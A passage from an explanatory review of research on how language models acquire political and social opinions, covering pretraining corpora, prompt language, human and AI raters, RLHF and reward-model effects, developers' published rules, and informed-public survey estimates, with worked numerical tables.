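The researchers also compared the pretraining text with the models' answers on eight policy issues. For each issue they calculated (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the result is 0.2. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varied the wording and instructions to make 72 versions of each, and collected 30 answers per version. The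 correlation between text and answers was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main corpus, and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

These correlations rest on only eight issues, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that models get their political stances from their training text. The four corpora are also so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that Olmo 3's answers would probably correlate almost as well with Falcon 2's training text. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model's own text produced its stances. Testing that would require changing the text and seeing whether the stances change. The language models that labelled the documents may also share the political leanings of the models under study.

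Even if the pretraining text produces the models' lean, the study links models to left-leaning writing rather than to educated writers. A trade union's website and a law professor's blog could both count as left-leaning, so the result supports the political explanation of models' stances more directly than the educational one.

### Whether another language brings another stance

If opinions come from pretraining text, a model trained on Turkish newspapers might answer differently in Turkish. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of this using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys. By default, the tested model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer from another country's perspective moved its answers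 towards that country's opinions, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the answers most similar to those of its speakers.

Later results seem to conflict. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that switching the prompt language usually steered models towards the opinions of its speakers, and did so more effectively than existing steering methods. But Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found almost no effect among English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They gave 15 multilingual models the 239 statements from the study of corpora and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable across wordings. On the overall left–right scale, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English. The clearest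 exception was the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian were somewhat greener.

The first study counted how often answers moved in the right direction, however slightly, while Weeber and colleagues tested whether the answers differed by more than chance. The first study also covered languages from around the world and questions about values such as religion and family. Countries differ more on these values than Western Europeans do on policy. A model could move slightly towards Turkish opinion when asked in Turkish and still be closer to Canadian opinion.

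A model that gives identical answers in five languages could still have learned separate opinions in each language that happen to agree. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained two models towards more left-wing or right-wing positions using only English party manifestos, and then tested them again in all five languages. The stances shifted by nearly the same amount in every language, including German and Italian. For these models, which were small and are now old, the language of the prompt had little effect on the stance.

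That finding makes the dominance of English more important. Text in a smaller language may do little to give a model the opinions of that language's speakers if the model also trains on much more English text that expresses different opinions. Some developers also apply English standards of quality to text in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a filter for 17 languages whose developers trained it on machine translations and the scores of English filters. Other projects train a separate filter for each language, which at least allows the standard for good writing to differ between Korean and English.

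Chinese models offer a partial test of whether different text produces different stances. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen, which Alibaba trained mainly on Chinese and English, matched Western countries less closely than GPT-3.5 did. BLOOM, an open model built to cover many languages, matched them least. These results are consistent with the text having an effect, although the models also differed in size and post-training. In the European study, however, the two DeepSeek models favoured much the same countries and social groups as the American and French models did. Newer Chinese models may have been trained on much of the same English web text as other models, or on the outputs of American models.

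Asking Chinese models in Chinese hasn't made them consistently better at predicting Chinese opinion either. When Qi and colleagues repeated their persona test with Chinese prompts, most models improved on a question about capitalism, and Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o improved on individualism, but DeepSeek-V3 hardly benefited. Because the models had personas, the test doesn't show whether their default stances change when a user writes in Chinese.

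### Why early base models didn't match educated people

The base models tested on OpinionQA best matched the opinions of poorer, politically moderate and Christian Americans, who are not the people one would expect to dominate the web. If educated people write most of the pretraining text, base models should match educated people best instead.

One explanation is that these models spread their answers almost evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued that such a model matches whichever group is most evenly divided. This can happen even if the model has learned graduates' opinions from its text, as long as it learned them only weakly. Suppose 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates answer yes to a question. The table shows what happens when a model's answers mix the graduates' answers with an even split.

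| Weight on graduates' answers | Model's probability of yes | Match score with graduates | Match score with non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 71% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With a weight of 30%, the model matches non-graduates almost perfectly, although all the text it learned from on the question came from graduates. If later training only made its answers more definite, it would switch to matching graduates without learning any new opinions. Therefore, if a base model and its post-trained version best match different groups, that is weak evidence that raters supplied the new opinions.

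This explanation fits the near-even answers that base models gave to census questions, as well as their weak stances and often unusable answers on policy issues. It is incomplete if base models lean clearly towards less educated people on questions where more and less educated people take opposite sides. Checking which side base models take on the 156 such questions that Liu and colleagues identified, with the options in every order, would largely settle this.

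The web contains a great deal of writing by ordinary people in forums and comment sections, so educated writers probably don't dominate the raw web. But this doesn't explain the match with religious moderates. Reddit's users in 2016 were young, male and fairly liberal, so a model that had absorbed their opinions should match young liberals instead. Their writing might help explain why all nine models in OpinionQA matched older people, widowed people and frequent churchgoers badly.

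The link between a writer's social position and survey answers may also be weak. Only about 5% of the documents in the four corpora take a political side, and reporters who write about abortion quote both sides and usually leave out their own views. On most survey questions, education makes little difference to the most common answer. A base model also continues text the way similar text usually continues. After a survey question, the most likely continuation may be a typical respondent's answer or a table of poll results, whoever wrote the surrounding article. The model would then drift towards average opinion even if every author in its corpus had a doctorate.

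Near-even answers are the best-supported of these explanations, and the weak link probably adds to their effect. Neither is evidence that less educated people wrote the text.

### What newer base models show

Newer base models have somewhat clearer stances. The Olmo 3 base model took a statistically significant position on six of the eight policy issues, leaning the same way as its post-trained versions but less strongly. Aldahoul and colleagues placed the base versions of three model families mostly near the political centre. These results are compatible, because weak left-leaning answers and near-even ones average out close to the centre. Together they suggest that pretraining sets the direction of a model's stance on many issues, but not its strength.

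Recent base models are also trained on synthetic text, not only on what people wrote on the web. After its main training stage, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. Most of that was mathematics and code, but it included Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as quiz questions, and about 6% was instructions with model answers. A left-leaning or educated tone in such a base model could come partly from other companies' assistants.

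Neither study compared base models with graduates and non-graduates, so it is still unclear whether newer base models answer like educated people. The models needed to test this may already exist. To choose their training mix, the SmolLM2 developers trained otherwise comparable models on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, then tested their knowledge and common sense. Giving an opinion survey to such models and to one trained on unfiltered FineWeb would show whether selecting educational text moves a model's answers towards those of educated people.

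## What raters, reward models and developers' rules contribute

If post-training makes a model's opinions match those of graduates, the raters are an obvious possible cause, since many of them have degrees. The developer's instructions to raters, the reward model that generalises from their choices, and the other language models that now do much of the rating could also strengthen an existing lean or introduce a new one.

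### How a 60/40 split becomes a near-unanimous answer

OpenAI described in unusual detail how it used example replies, comparisons and a reward model to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and that the researchers trained the reward model on every pair within each ranking (six pairs for four replies, 36 for nine). The reward model then scored the language model's answers to about 31,000 prompts. No rater judged these answers, so on subjects the raters never saw, the outcome depends on how the reward model extrapolates from their rankings.

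Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, the odds that a rater prefers reply A to reply B are e^(a − b), where a and b are the replies' scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about 0.41 points higher than B, because e^0.41 is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. At this stage, the scores still preserve the 60/40 split.

The next step can destroy it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a model trained only to get the highest score would always give answer A, even if raters were split 51 to 49. Developers therefore penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training runs to completion, the result is

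new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((a − b)/β)

When raters split 60/40, the last term is 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, a β of 1 produces new odds of 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' split, and a β of 0.1 produces odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The table shows the probability of answer A for three starting models.

| Before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
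|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

The first row shows that a model can end up giving only one answer even when its raters disagreed. The last row shows that feedback can fail to reverse a strong tendency from an earlier stage. The starting model was so likely to answer B that B is still its more likely answer after training, even though most raters preferred A.

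Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which would make answer A practically certain if the model started undecided. Real training usually stops earlier, and real replies are whole texts rather than a choice between two letters, so the formula shows a tendency and doesn't predict actual percentages. Xiao and colleagues also tested a different penalty that rewards varied answers, which reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for the smaller OPT 1.3B. The training method therefore causes part of the collapse, regardless of who the raters are.

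The choice of raters matters most when opinion is evenly divided, because a slightly unrepresentative pool could then reverse a model's answer. By the same arithmetic, with β at 0.02 and an undecided starting model, a pool in which 48% prefer A would produce a model that gives A about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if 52% prefer A. On most OpinionQA questions, graduates and less educated people have the same most common answer, so either group would push the model towards it.

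### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. The highest qualification was an undergraduate degree for ten of them, a master's for seven and a high school diploma for two. About three-quarters were under 35, and none were 65 or older. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

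*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's earlier raters had a range of educational backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. Developers soon came to expect qualifications from raters, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a good level of education and excellent English as requirements for high-quality feedback.

OpinionQA found that OpenAI's post-trained models had moved towards the opinions of educated, liberal and well-off Americans, and the Stanford HAI researchers noticed that the raters in the InstructGPT survey had a similar profile. They cautioned that they couldn't conclude that the raters had caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind the models it sold.

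Several details also fit badly with the idea that the models picked up their raters' opinions. Some raters were from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, yet OpenAI's post-trained models did not move towards the opinions of Muslims. There is little reason to expect contractors in the Philippines to share the opinions of Americans who earn over $100,000 a year. The absence of older raters can't fully explain the poor match with people over 65 either, since the base models matched them badly before any rater was involved. The raters clearly resemble the best-matched Americans only in education, and graduates in Dhaka and Boston may disagree on most of Pew's questions.

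Academic researchers have since recruited raters much more broadly. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. It also records their education, employment, religion and other traits, which would let researchers train one reward model on graduates' ratings and another on everyone else's.

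Since 2025, commercial developers have increasingly paid doctors, lawyers, programmers and people with doctorates to write and check specialist answers. This makes the average rater even less like the mass public, but it may have little effect on models' political stances, because specialists mostly judge whether answers are correct. For example, a tax lawyer who corrects an answer about deductions expresses no opinion on how high taxes should be.

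Developers often use a language model as the rater for more routine comparisons. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied four chat models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human comparisons, while the other three had learned from comparisons made by GPT-4.

Ryan and colleagues asked these models 245 survey questions at each available stage of training and compared the answers with people's answers in seven countries. In all four cases, post-training increased the model's agreement with Americans relative to its agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. It made no clear difference relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia. GPT-4 was the rater for three of the models, so human raters cannot have directly caused the shift in those three. They may have caused it indirectly, because OpenAI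 had trained GPT-4 on human feedback. People also wrote some of the example replies for these models.

The example replies may matter more than the comparisons. In another test, Ryan and colleagues had the models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Training on example replies raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians, and later training on comparisons changed accuracy much less. The test measures comprehension of dialects, not opinions, but it gives reason to examine who or what wrote the examples as well as who ranked the replies.

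### What reward models favour

If raters' opinions reach language models through reward models, the reward models should favour the opinions of educated people. The seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* did the opposite. People with incomes under $30,000 had the second-best average rank of 60 American groups, while postgraduates and people earning $100,000 or more ranked much lower.

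The study's method weakens this apparently strong evidence against the raters' influence. The study used a reward model to score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into probabilities to get a distribution of opinions. If the scores are close together, the probabilities are nearly equal, which would match the most divided groups best, as may have happened with early base models. The rest of the ranking is consistent with this. Independents matched better than either Democrats or Republicans, and both the very liberal and the very conservative were near the bottom.

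A reward model that matches non-graduates best can still produce a language model that matches graduates. In the earlier example, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates answer yes. Suppose the reward model scores yes 0.2 points above no, and language-model training starts with β at 0.1 from a model that gives yes and no equal probability.

| | Probability of yes | Match score with graduates | Match score with non-graduates |
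|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 55% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Language model trained on its scores | 88% | 0.92 | 0.72 |

A reward model may mildly prefer the answer that both graduates and non-graduates prefer, and training may exaggerate that preference. *Reward Model Perspectives* doesn't show that this happened, but its result doesn't rule it out. A better test would use only questions on which the two groups take opposite sides and record which side's answer the reward model scores higher.

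A language model also doesn't always pick up the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train the chat model Starling on 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit. On average, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. Starling did not seem to pick up this bias.

Reward models appear to lean left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. Three widely used open reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model leaned furthest left, but the three also differed in their training data.

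The researchers then tested whether a preference for truth could produce this lean. They trained small base models from the Pythia family to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts, including school science and entries based on Wikipedia. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, the resulting reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

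The results by topic don't strongly support the interpretation that left-leaning statements score higher because they are more often true. The table shows the left-leaning statement's advantage in reward points for each topic, calculated by adding the topic's estimated effect to the overall one. The two columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
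|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Health care | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |

The reward models trained on facts lean further left on unions and immigration, which involve more questions of value, than on climate change. If truth explained the lean, it should be strongest on climate change, where the science is settled. These models hardly lean left at all on health care, where chatbots are especially liberal. On taxation, both kinds of reward model slightly prefer the right-leaning statement.

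Fulay and colleagues also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a stylistic feature, such as fewer negations. A simple program that only counts short sequences of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four collections. The researchers leave the cause open. Since the facts contained almost no politics, the lean most likely comes from the base model, which may have learned from its pretraining text that certain political positions tend to appear alongside accurate or scientific writing.

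### The same feedback on different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inheritance directly. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model to give scores. The researchers compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

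The Gemma reward models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama ones gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom". The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

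These reward models had learned from different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With roughly 100,000, the two came close together, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A large gap remained in a pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

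Pretraining is the best explanation for where the gap began. The researchers started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so post-training could have caused it, but the versions with only pretraining showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

If reward models also inherit preferences about taxes or immigration, a developer could hire a perfectly representative pool of raters and still get a reward model with a lean from its pretraining text. However, words like "love" and "freedom" are very different from survey questions, and neither is a particularly elite value. The experiment shows that a reward model can inherit a lean and that the lean can last, but it did not measure how large the effect is for opinions that divide graduates from other people.

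The reverse experiment would train one base model on feedback from different groups of raters. Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited version. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had been trained on. Guessing would give 50%, and two raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so neither figure could have been much higher.

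Swapping one group of these contractors for another would therefore have changed the reward model little. This is weak evidence about social position, because nearly all the contractors who answered the survey had degrees and most of the work wasn't political. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and many others were for tasks such as summaries, brainstorming or rewrites. Two people with opposite views on immigration can agree on which summary of a news article is better.

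### One open model, stage by stage

Researchers can also follow a single model through its training. Olmo 3 suits this well because its developers released the intermediate versions and the data for each stage. After pretraining, the model learned from example replies, then from comparisons between replies, with no separate reward model, and finally from tasks that were mostly mathematics and code.

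In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, the study described earlier, about 2.5% of the post-training documents take a political side, roughly half the share in the pretraining text. But left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the example replies and by 4.5 to 1 in the comparisons, both well above the ratio in any of the pretraining corpora.

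The example replies supported left-leaning positions significantly more strongly than the pretraining text did on five of eight policy issues, including welfare, the environment and migration. The comparison data did so on three.

The model's own stances grew stronger during post-training, and two explanations fit this equally well. Post-training may have sharpened stances the model already had, as it would have even with politically balanced examples, or the one-sided examples may have taught the model to be more left-wing. The correlation between the data and the model's stances on the eight issues is 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after training on the example replies, and this rise is too small to show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by training the same base model again without the political examples, or with equal numbers from each side.

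An older version of the model gave a different result. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's leanings on 32 Supreme Court cases with its post-training data and found no significant correlation. Only 15 of the cases had relevant documents in the example replies, and only 10 had them in the comparisons, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. These counts do show how little some post-training data contains about specific political disputes. On disputes the data doesn't cover, a model's final stance must come from pretraining or from generalisation.

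*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looks at bias more generally in Olmo 3. The proportion of bias it measured rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after the example replies, 46.2% after the comparisons and 51.5% at the end of training. Bias that the paper classes as deep made up more than half of the initial 17.8% and hardly changed afterwards, so nearly all the growth was in shallow bias. The example replies accounted for more than half of the increase, which fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that this stage had the larger effect.

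*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined which of Olmo 3's internal units are involved in stereotypes about social groups. The distribution of these units across the model's layers barely changed between eight post-training versions, and the study concludes that the model mostly learned these patterns in pretraining. This is an inference, because the study did not examine versions from pretraining. The two studies' results are compatible, since training can change how strongly a model expresses something without changing where it is stored. But neither study tests whether a model answers like graduates, and a stereotype is not an opinion on policy.

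All this evidence on training stages comes from one family of models. In Olmo 3, post-training seems to amplify stances much more than it reverses them. The same may not hold for commercial models, whose developers put far more work into deciding how their assistants should handle politics.

### Developers' instructions and published rules

OpenAI's researchers influenced even the early raters' judgments. The company chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how replies should be ranked, with a rough minimum of 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were therefore training the model on their own preferences too. If elite opinions entered InstructGPT through people, the researchers are at least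 as plausible a source as the contractors.

Some of the instructions to raters could have affected the model's political stances. The rating form asked whether a reply expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. The guidelines for the final evaluation listed environmental damage and biased language about particular groups among the harms to avoid, and described promoting conspiracies as untruthful. Raters who followed these guidelines might prefer more environmentalist or socially liberal replies, whatever their own politics. But the guidelines were for the evaluation, and during training the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first.

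InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. A chatbot's tendency to present both sides of the tariff debate could have a similar origin.

But how the raters were selected and instructed may not have mattered much for everyday tasks. A second group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test or produced any of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

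Developers now publish much more detailed rules and use some of them in training. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions on them. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says its models should take an objective point of view by default. It says they should describe the main perspectives on a disputed subject without implying that all are equally well supported.

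A model that followed these rules would agree with subject experts on questions they have settled. It could report that most economists think tariffs make a country poorer, and still present the case for protecting particular industries. The rules give it no reason to favour either side on how many immigrants to admit. So the rules could explain the agreement with experts that Fulay and colleagues found in older models on five settled topics, but not the liberal lean on contested proposals.

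Surveys may also be a poor test of the effect of written rules. A questionnaire requires one answer to the kind of question that the model is supposed to treat with balance under the rules. If the model picks one, its choice may depend on stances it learned in other parts of its training, which the rules did little to change. The rules should have more effect on an open-ended question about immigration, because the model can give several views.

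Someone still has to decide which questions are settled. Most people would agree that vaccines are a settled question and abortion isn't, but the effects of the minimum wage or rent control are harder to classify. Developers' staff make many of these decisions when they write rules and choose examples, and a model then applies those decisions to cases that nobody discussed. A graduate who reads mostly expert commentary may consider more questions settled than the average voter would. A developer could measure the rules' effect by training two copies of a model, one with the rules on political topics and one without, and giving both the same survey.

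### Stances that follow the developer

Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures, and found that the models' judgments tended to reflect their creators' outlook. That result alone can't separate the effects of developers' choices from those of pretraining text, because Chinese and American companies may also collect different text.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made that separation by testing seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, before and after post-training. They described international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, because a model that really favoured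 one country should then choose the other.

Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. The probability that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose China rose from about 46% to about 95% after post-training. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

Qwen is the most informative case because its slight preference against China became a strong preference for China. Amplifying a preference can't reverse it, so Alibaba's post-training must have added something. The Western base models already leaned slightly against China, so amplification could explain their shifts, as it could Olmo 3's.

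The overall pattern is less certain. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, six or more of the seven would move toward favouring their developer's country about 6% of the time. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The seventh base model, GLM 4, already had strong preferences and may have been through some post-training before its release. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the other base models' near-neutral answers could also mean that the questions failed to bring out stances the models had learned.

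The study's title also goes further than its evidence. Bladon and Bent did not examine who wrote the example replies, who or what compared them, or what rules the companies set. Their results show that the change happened in post-training, but not that human raters caused it. A government's legal requirements, a manager's decision or another model's feedback could have had the same effect.

Developers' influence may also be narrower than these results suggest. In the European study, DeepSeek's models matched mostly the same countries and social groups as the American and French models. A company has obvious reasons to control its model's answers about its own government, and fewer to control those about trust between neighbours or equality at work. But Grok's more right-wing writing in the Swedish audit suggests that a developer can also shift a model's stances on domestic issues when it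 wants to.

Comparing models from different developers can help show whether developers' nationality affects the opinions models express, because several countries have large AI companies. It can't isolate the effect of education, because highly educated people run the technical work at all of these companies. Their shared background could give every model a similar lean. To test this, researchers would have to vary the people involved within a single project. For example, they could start with copies of the same base model and have graduates and non-graduates separately write the rules and example replies and make the comparisons used to train each copy.

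## Whether the match reflects knowledge or social position

Tracing a model's answers to graduates' writing or ratings would not show whether graduates give those answers because they know more or because they have different jobs, friends and values. A model that agrees with graduates could have picked up facts or the outlook of a social class. Political scientists have tried to separate the effects of knowledge and social position in humans with informed-public estimates, which use statistics to estimate what a population would think if all its members were well informed but otherwise unchanged.

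### How the estimate works

The method needs a survey that records people's opinions and social traits and also gives them a short quiz about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes the version that the political scientist Scott Althaus used. The quiz asks, for example, what office a named politician holds, which party has a majority in Congress and how the budget deficit has changed. Researchers then fit an equation that predicts a person's opinion from their quiz score and traits. If the only trait is whether someone has a degree, the equation is

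probability of support = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = a + bK + cG + dKG

K is the quiz score, from 0 to 1, and G is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. b measures how much knowledge shifts non-graduates' answers, and c measures how far uninformed graduates differ from uninformed non-graduates. The last term, the interaction, lets knowledge shift graduates' answers by a different amount. The equations researchers use include a dozen or more traits, such as income, religion, race, party and region. To get the estimate, researchers set everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leave all other traits unchanged and average the predictions.

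The table applies this to three invented questions. Graduates are 30% of the population, and 60% of them are informed, compared with 20% of non-graduates.

| Proposal | Support among non-graduates: uninformed / informed | Support among graduates: uninformed / informed | Public | All graduates | Informed public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise tariffs | 70% / 40% | 50% / 30% | 56% | 38% | 37% |
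| Keep shops closed on Sundays, by tradition | 60% / 60% | 35% / 35% | 52.5% | 35% | 52.5% |
| End tax relief on mortgages | 50% / 70% | 30% / 50% | 50% | 42% | 64% |

For tariffs, support is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64% among non-graduates and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38% among graduates. Weighting the two groups by size gives 56% for the public. If everyone were informed, support would be 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of about 38% matches graduates and the informed public equally well, so we can't tell from its answer which of them it resembles. Much of the evidence that models agree with experts on trade has this weakness.

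On Sunday closing, knowledge doesn't change anyone's answer, so the informed public stays at 52.5%, and a model at 35% reflects social position. The mortgage question is the most useful of the three because knowledge and social position have opposite effects on the answers. Informed people in this example are more willing to end the tax relief, but graduates, who are more likely to own expensive homes, are less willing. A model at 64% would match the informed public, and one at 42% would match graduates.

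The same test works for models that give only one answer, because it only requires knowing which side that answer supports. Most graduates would vote against ending the tax relief, while most of the informed public would vote to end it.

The regression compares informed and uninformed people of the same kind, which avoids a problem with polling only the people who do well on the quiz. In this example, graduates make up 56% of informed people but only 30% of the population, so such a poll would put support for Sunday closing at 46%. That would look like a 6.5-point effect of knowledge, although knowledge has no effect here.

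### What the estimates have found

In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) concludes from American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 that opinion polls often misrepresent the public because political knowledge is low and unevenly spread. Ahlstrom-Vij reports the fuller results from Althaus's 2003 book. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum changed an average individual's probability of supporting a policy by 12.8 percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the public as a whole moved by an average of 6.5 points. The informed public was less conservative than the real one on social policy, the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and the scope of government.

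Language models' opinions only partly follow those directions. Their liberal stances on climate match those of Althaus's informed public, but their support for a larger welfare state and more government spending seems harder to explain by knowledge, because informed Americans wanted tighter limits on government. The comparison is loose, since the surveys are decades old and the categories are broad, but it suggests that "better informed" and "more liberal" are different directions, which researchers could tell apart with questions about the size of government.

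The effects on elections are smaller. Larry Bartels estimated that Democrats did almost two percentage points better, and sitting presidents' parties almost five points better, than they would have if voters had been fully informed. None of the six presidential elections he studied would have had a different winner. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) cites Bartels and a 2001 study by Martin Gilens as evidence that well-informed people vote differently from poorly informed people with similar observable traits.

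Bryan Caplan adapted the method to economics. He measured knowledge by a doctorate in economics instead of a quiz score, and asked what the public would think if it had one but kept its own income, job security and politics. In the essay that opens Cato Unbound's *Majority Fools?*, he reports that adjusting for income, income growth, job security, gender and race reduces the gap between economists and the public only mildly. He later estimated that self-interest and ideology together explain at most a fifth of the gap, and attributed the rest to economists' knowledge.

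The adjustments do not justify that conclusion. They rule out particular explanations, but the remaining difference could reflect knowledge or anything else that distinguishes economists from people with similar incomes and politics. For example, people who already like markets may be more likely to study economics, and years among colleagues who agree with one another could strengthen economists' opinions without adding to their knowledge.

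No published study seems to have made an informed-public estimate and compared language models with it, although a limited search could easily have missed one. The data are available, since the American National Election Studies and the British Election Study have both asked knowledge questions alongside policy questions for decades. Researchers could calculate where the public, graduates and the informed public stand on each policy question, select the questions on which graduates and the informed public differ, and put those to models without a persona. Giving models the knowledge questions too would not help, because a current model would answer nearly all of them correctly. People with perfect scores still disagree about policy, so a perfect score doesn't show where a stance came from.

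### Knowledge, or something that goes with it

Informed-public estimates treat the difference between informed and uninformed people of the same type as the effect of knowledge. But informed non-graduates may differ from uninformed ones in ways the survey doesn't record, such as having more educated parents, office jobs or graduate friends. If so, the quiz score partly reflects class, and the estimated effect of knowledge will include some of the effect of social position.

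If only half of the difference between informed and uninformed people in the tariff example came from knowledge, informing everyone would lower support among uninformed non-graduates from 70% to 55%, not 40%, and among uninformed graduates from 50% to 40%. True support among an informed public would be about 47%, not the standard estimate of 37%. A model at 38% would then be much closer to graduates than to the informed public, but the standard estimate would make it impossible to tell which of the two it matched.

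Ahlstrom-Vij gives several reasons to trust the quizzes. Scores agree with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are, and people who score higher are more likely to vote and to have opinions at all. The estimated effects are also largest among groups that tend to know less about politics, such as people who left school early, the poor and people in rural areas. This last reason is weak, because a quiz that measured class would produce the same pattern.

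Quizzes of this kind also miss much of what people know. Someone who has lived through a factory closure knows things about trade that questions about Congress don't capture. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the method preserves such knowledge by holding income, race and similar traits constant. This works only to the extent that those traits reflect the experience, and two people with the same income and race can have very different working lives.

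The choice of traits matters too. In an illustrative analysis of the 2017 British Election Study, Ahlstrom-Vij estimated how an informed public would have voted in the 2016 referendum on EU membership. Of the 1,467 people in the sample, all of whom had given complete answers, 49.4% had voted to remain.

| Traits held constant | Estimated Remain vote if fully informed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits only | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
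| The same, plus party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| The same, plus a measure of authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

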